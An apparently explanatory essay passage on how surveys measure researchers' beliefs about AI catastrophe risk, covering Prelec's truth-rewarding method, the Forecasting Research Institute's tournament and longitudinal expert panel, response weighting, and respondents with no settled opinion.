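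Prelec's proof assumes a large number of respondents who start with the same beliefs about the field and who, if they share an opinion, draw the same conclusions from it. Researchers don't fit this description very well. Honesty is also the best strategy only if most other respondents are honest.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method in a 2012 study of questionable research practices among psychologists. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at US universities, and 2,155 answered. They asked all of them to admit to practices that could embarrass them, and promised a donation to charity in return. They told one randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful its answers were, as judged by Prelec's method.

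| Practice | Admitted with an ordinary donation | Admitted with a donation for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the report | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions of the most common practice hardly changed, while admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled from a very low level. This would be expected if psychologists had mostly been hiding the practices they were ashamed of, but nobody could check their answers against what they had done. The psychologists also knew what they had done, whereas a researcher asked about the year 2100 may not have a definite belief to report.

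A slightly larger donation may be enough to overcome embarrassment, but it won't persuade an employee who thinks she could lose her job for answering honestly. The die offers her more protection.

AI Impacts and Michael and colleagues both asked AI researchers about catastrophe directly. Michael and colleagues collected the two kinds of answer that Prelec's method needs, but they gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute says it might use Prelec's method, among others, to reward members of its AI panel, but it did not use such methods in the panel's first three surveys.

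Anthropic's August staff survey had 1,334 respondents, which would have been enough for a useful test of whether fear affected their answers. If half had answered an ordinary question about catastrophe and half had answered it using a die, a gap of about seven points between the two results would have been too large to attribute to chance. It would have suggested that some employees were not answering the ordinary question candidly, unless many people had failed to follow the die procedure.

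### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly tried to improve forecasts by choosing participants carefully, paying them well and asking them to explain their forecasts. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others.

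Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to pay them. For long-range questions, the institute instead rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but they can earn the reward without being accurate about the future.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They argued for months but hardly moved any closer. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's view of the next 75 years.

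Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so a different group of experts might have disagreed less with the superforecasters.

The institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. These estimates show how far apart informed people can be, but not how common either view is, because the institute chose participants from both sides.

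### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started a standing panel, which it plans to survey every month for at least three years. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and roughly 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry.

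The institute found most of the experts through lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and research staff at think tanks. It also asked invitees to recommend others, including two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Referrals usually fill a panel with like-minded friends, and asking for people who would probably disagree was a sensible way to limit this.

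Experts receive $2,000 a year, or about $167 for each survey. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, compared with 16 minutes for AI Impacts' questionnaire. Experts also explain their forecasts in writing, which makes it harder to enter a number without thinking.

Panel members can also win prizes for accuracy, under a scoring rule that discourages them from shading their forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A member who privately believes the chance is 30% expects an average penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 10% to sound sensible. The rule works only for events that will be settled while the panel still exists. Murphy and colleagues also note that large prizes for the best forecasters can tempt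 people to exaggerate, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest.

Murphy and colleagues describe the members by field and employer and publish the results by group. Readers therefore can't tell which expert made which forecast. The institute can, because it has to work out who earned a prize, so members need to trust it with their answers.

Participation was low despite good pay. Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. The rate was 11% among policy specialists and 3.5% among people in industry.

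The institute knew enough about the people it invited to measure some of this imbalance. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of its original target group but 8% of those who answered the first survey, a selection ratio of about 0.4. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents, a selection ratio of about 2.4. The institute's broad definition of those ties included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

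Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose 60% of respondents with ties to effective altruism expect some event, and 20% of the others do. The first group makes up 28% of respondents, so the unweighted total is 31%. If weighting cuts that group's share to 14%, the total falls to 26%. In the real data, weighting made no meaningful difference to the main results.

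Each employee of a leading AI company counted about twice in the results. If the employees who felt free to join the panel were less worried than colleagues who stayed away, counting them twice would repeat that bias instead of correcting it.

Some of the best-informed respondents skip questions because they have inside information. A confidential survey can't remove this item nonresponse, because these respondents are keeping their employers' secrets rather than protecting themselves. Their missing forecasts could be higher or lower than the rest, depending on what they know.

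Members also leave, and the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second, then by only 4% in the third. The institute tracks changes in opinion by comparing answers from the same people, as Engelberg and colleagues recommend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later.

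Experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How much the panel disagrees

Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement from uncertainty. On many questions, panel members give a range as well as a best guess. The total variation in the panel's forecasts is the average variance within each member's forecast, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance between members' central forecasts, which measures disagreement.

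Suppose one forecaster expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100. Each forecast is 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total. In the real panel, across all the questions that let members express uncertainty, 51% of the variation came from differences between forecasters and 49% from uncertainty within each forecast.

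The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. A quarter of experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small, so most of the disagreement was within these groups. Adding more economists to a survey would probably not change its results much.

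In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
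| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately helps to distinguish experts who are pessimistic about risk from those who simply expect fast progress. Suppose two experts both accept the table's figures for 2100. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress a 90% chance, so her overall estimate is 2.8%. The second gives rapid progress a 60% chance, so his is 6.8%. In an ordinary survey, they would appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how quickly it will improve. The published medians don't show how widely the experts' answers varied within each scenario.

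Even the organizers of a careful panel can misreport what its members think. In the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, members predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A member who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording.

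### People who have no forecast or won't give one

Methods that protect privacy can't correct for answers from people who have no opinion. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 20 are worried about a catastrophe, 50 are not, and 30 have never thought about it and answer yes or no at random. A direct survey in which nobody hides their opinion will find, on average, that 35% are worried. Randomised response will give the same average, with a larger margin of error. Both results are 15 points too high because, on average, half of the 30 researchers with no opinion will say they are worried.

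When a question's wording greatly changes the answers, many respondents may not have settled views. The college graduates in Karger's experiment can hardly have had them, since their estimates of extinction risk fell nearly a million-fold when the format of the question changed.

Letting respondents decline to give an opinion helps a little. Michael and colleagues let researchers say that they were not well enough informed, that the question was badly posed or that they preferred not to answer. On each question, fewer than 20% chose any of these options. Most researchers may have had an opinion, or they may have found it easier to tick "weakly disagree" than to admit that they didn't.

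Asking people the same question again is a better check, because someone who answers at random will probably answer differently the second time. Of the panel members and others who rated AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. Most of them seem to have had fairly stable views on that question, though some may have remembered their first answer.

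Other experts have clear views and still refuse to answer. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He said so under his own name, so he evidently wasn't afraid of being identified, and hiding his answers with a die or a list would not have changed his mind. He might have answered different questions, particularly if sceptics had helped to write them.
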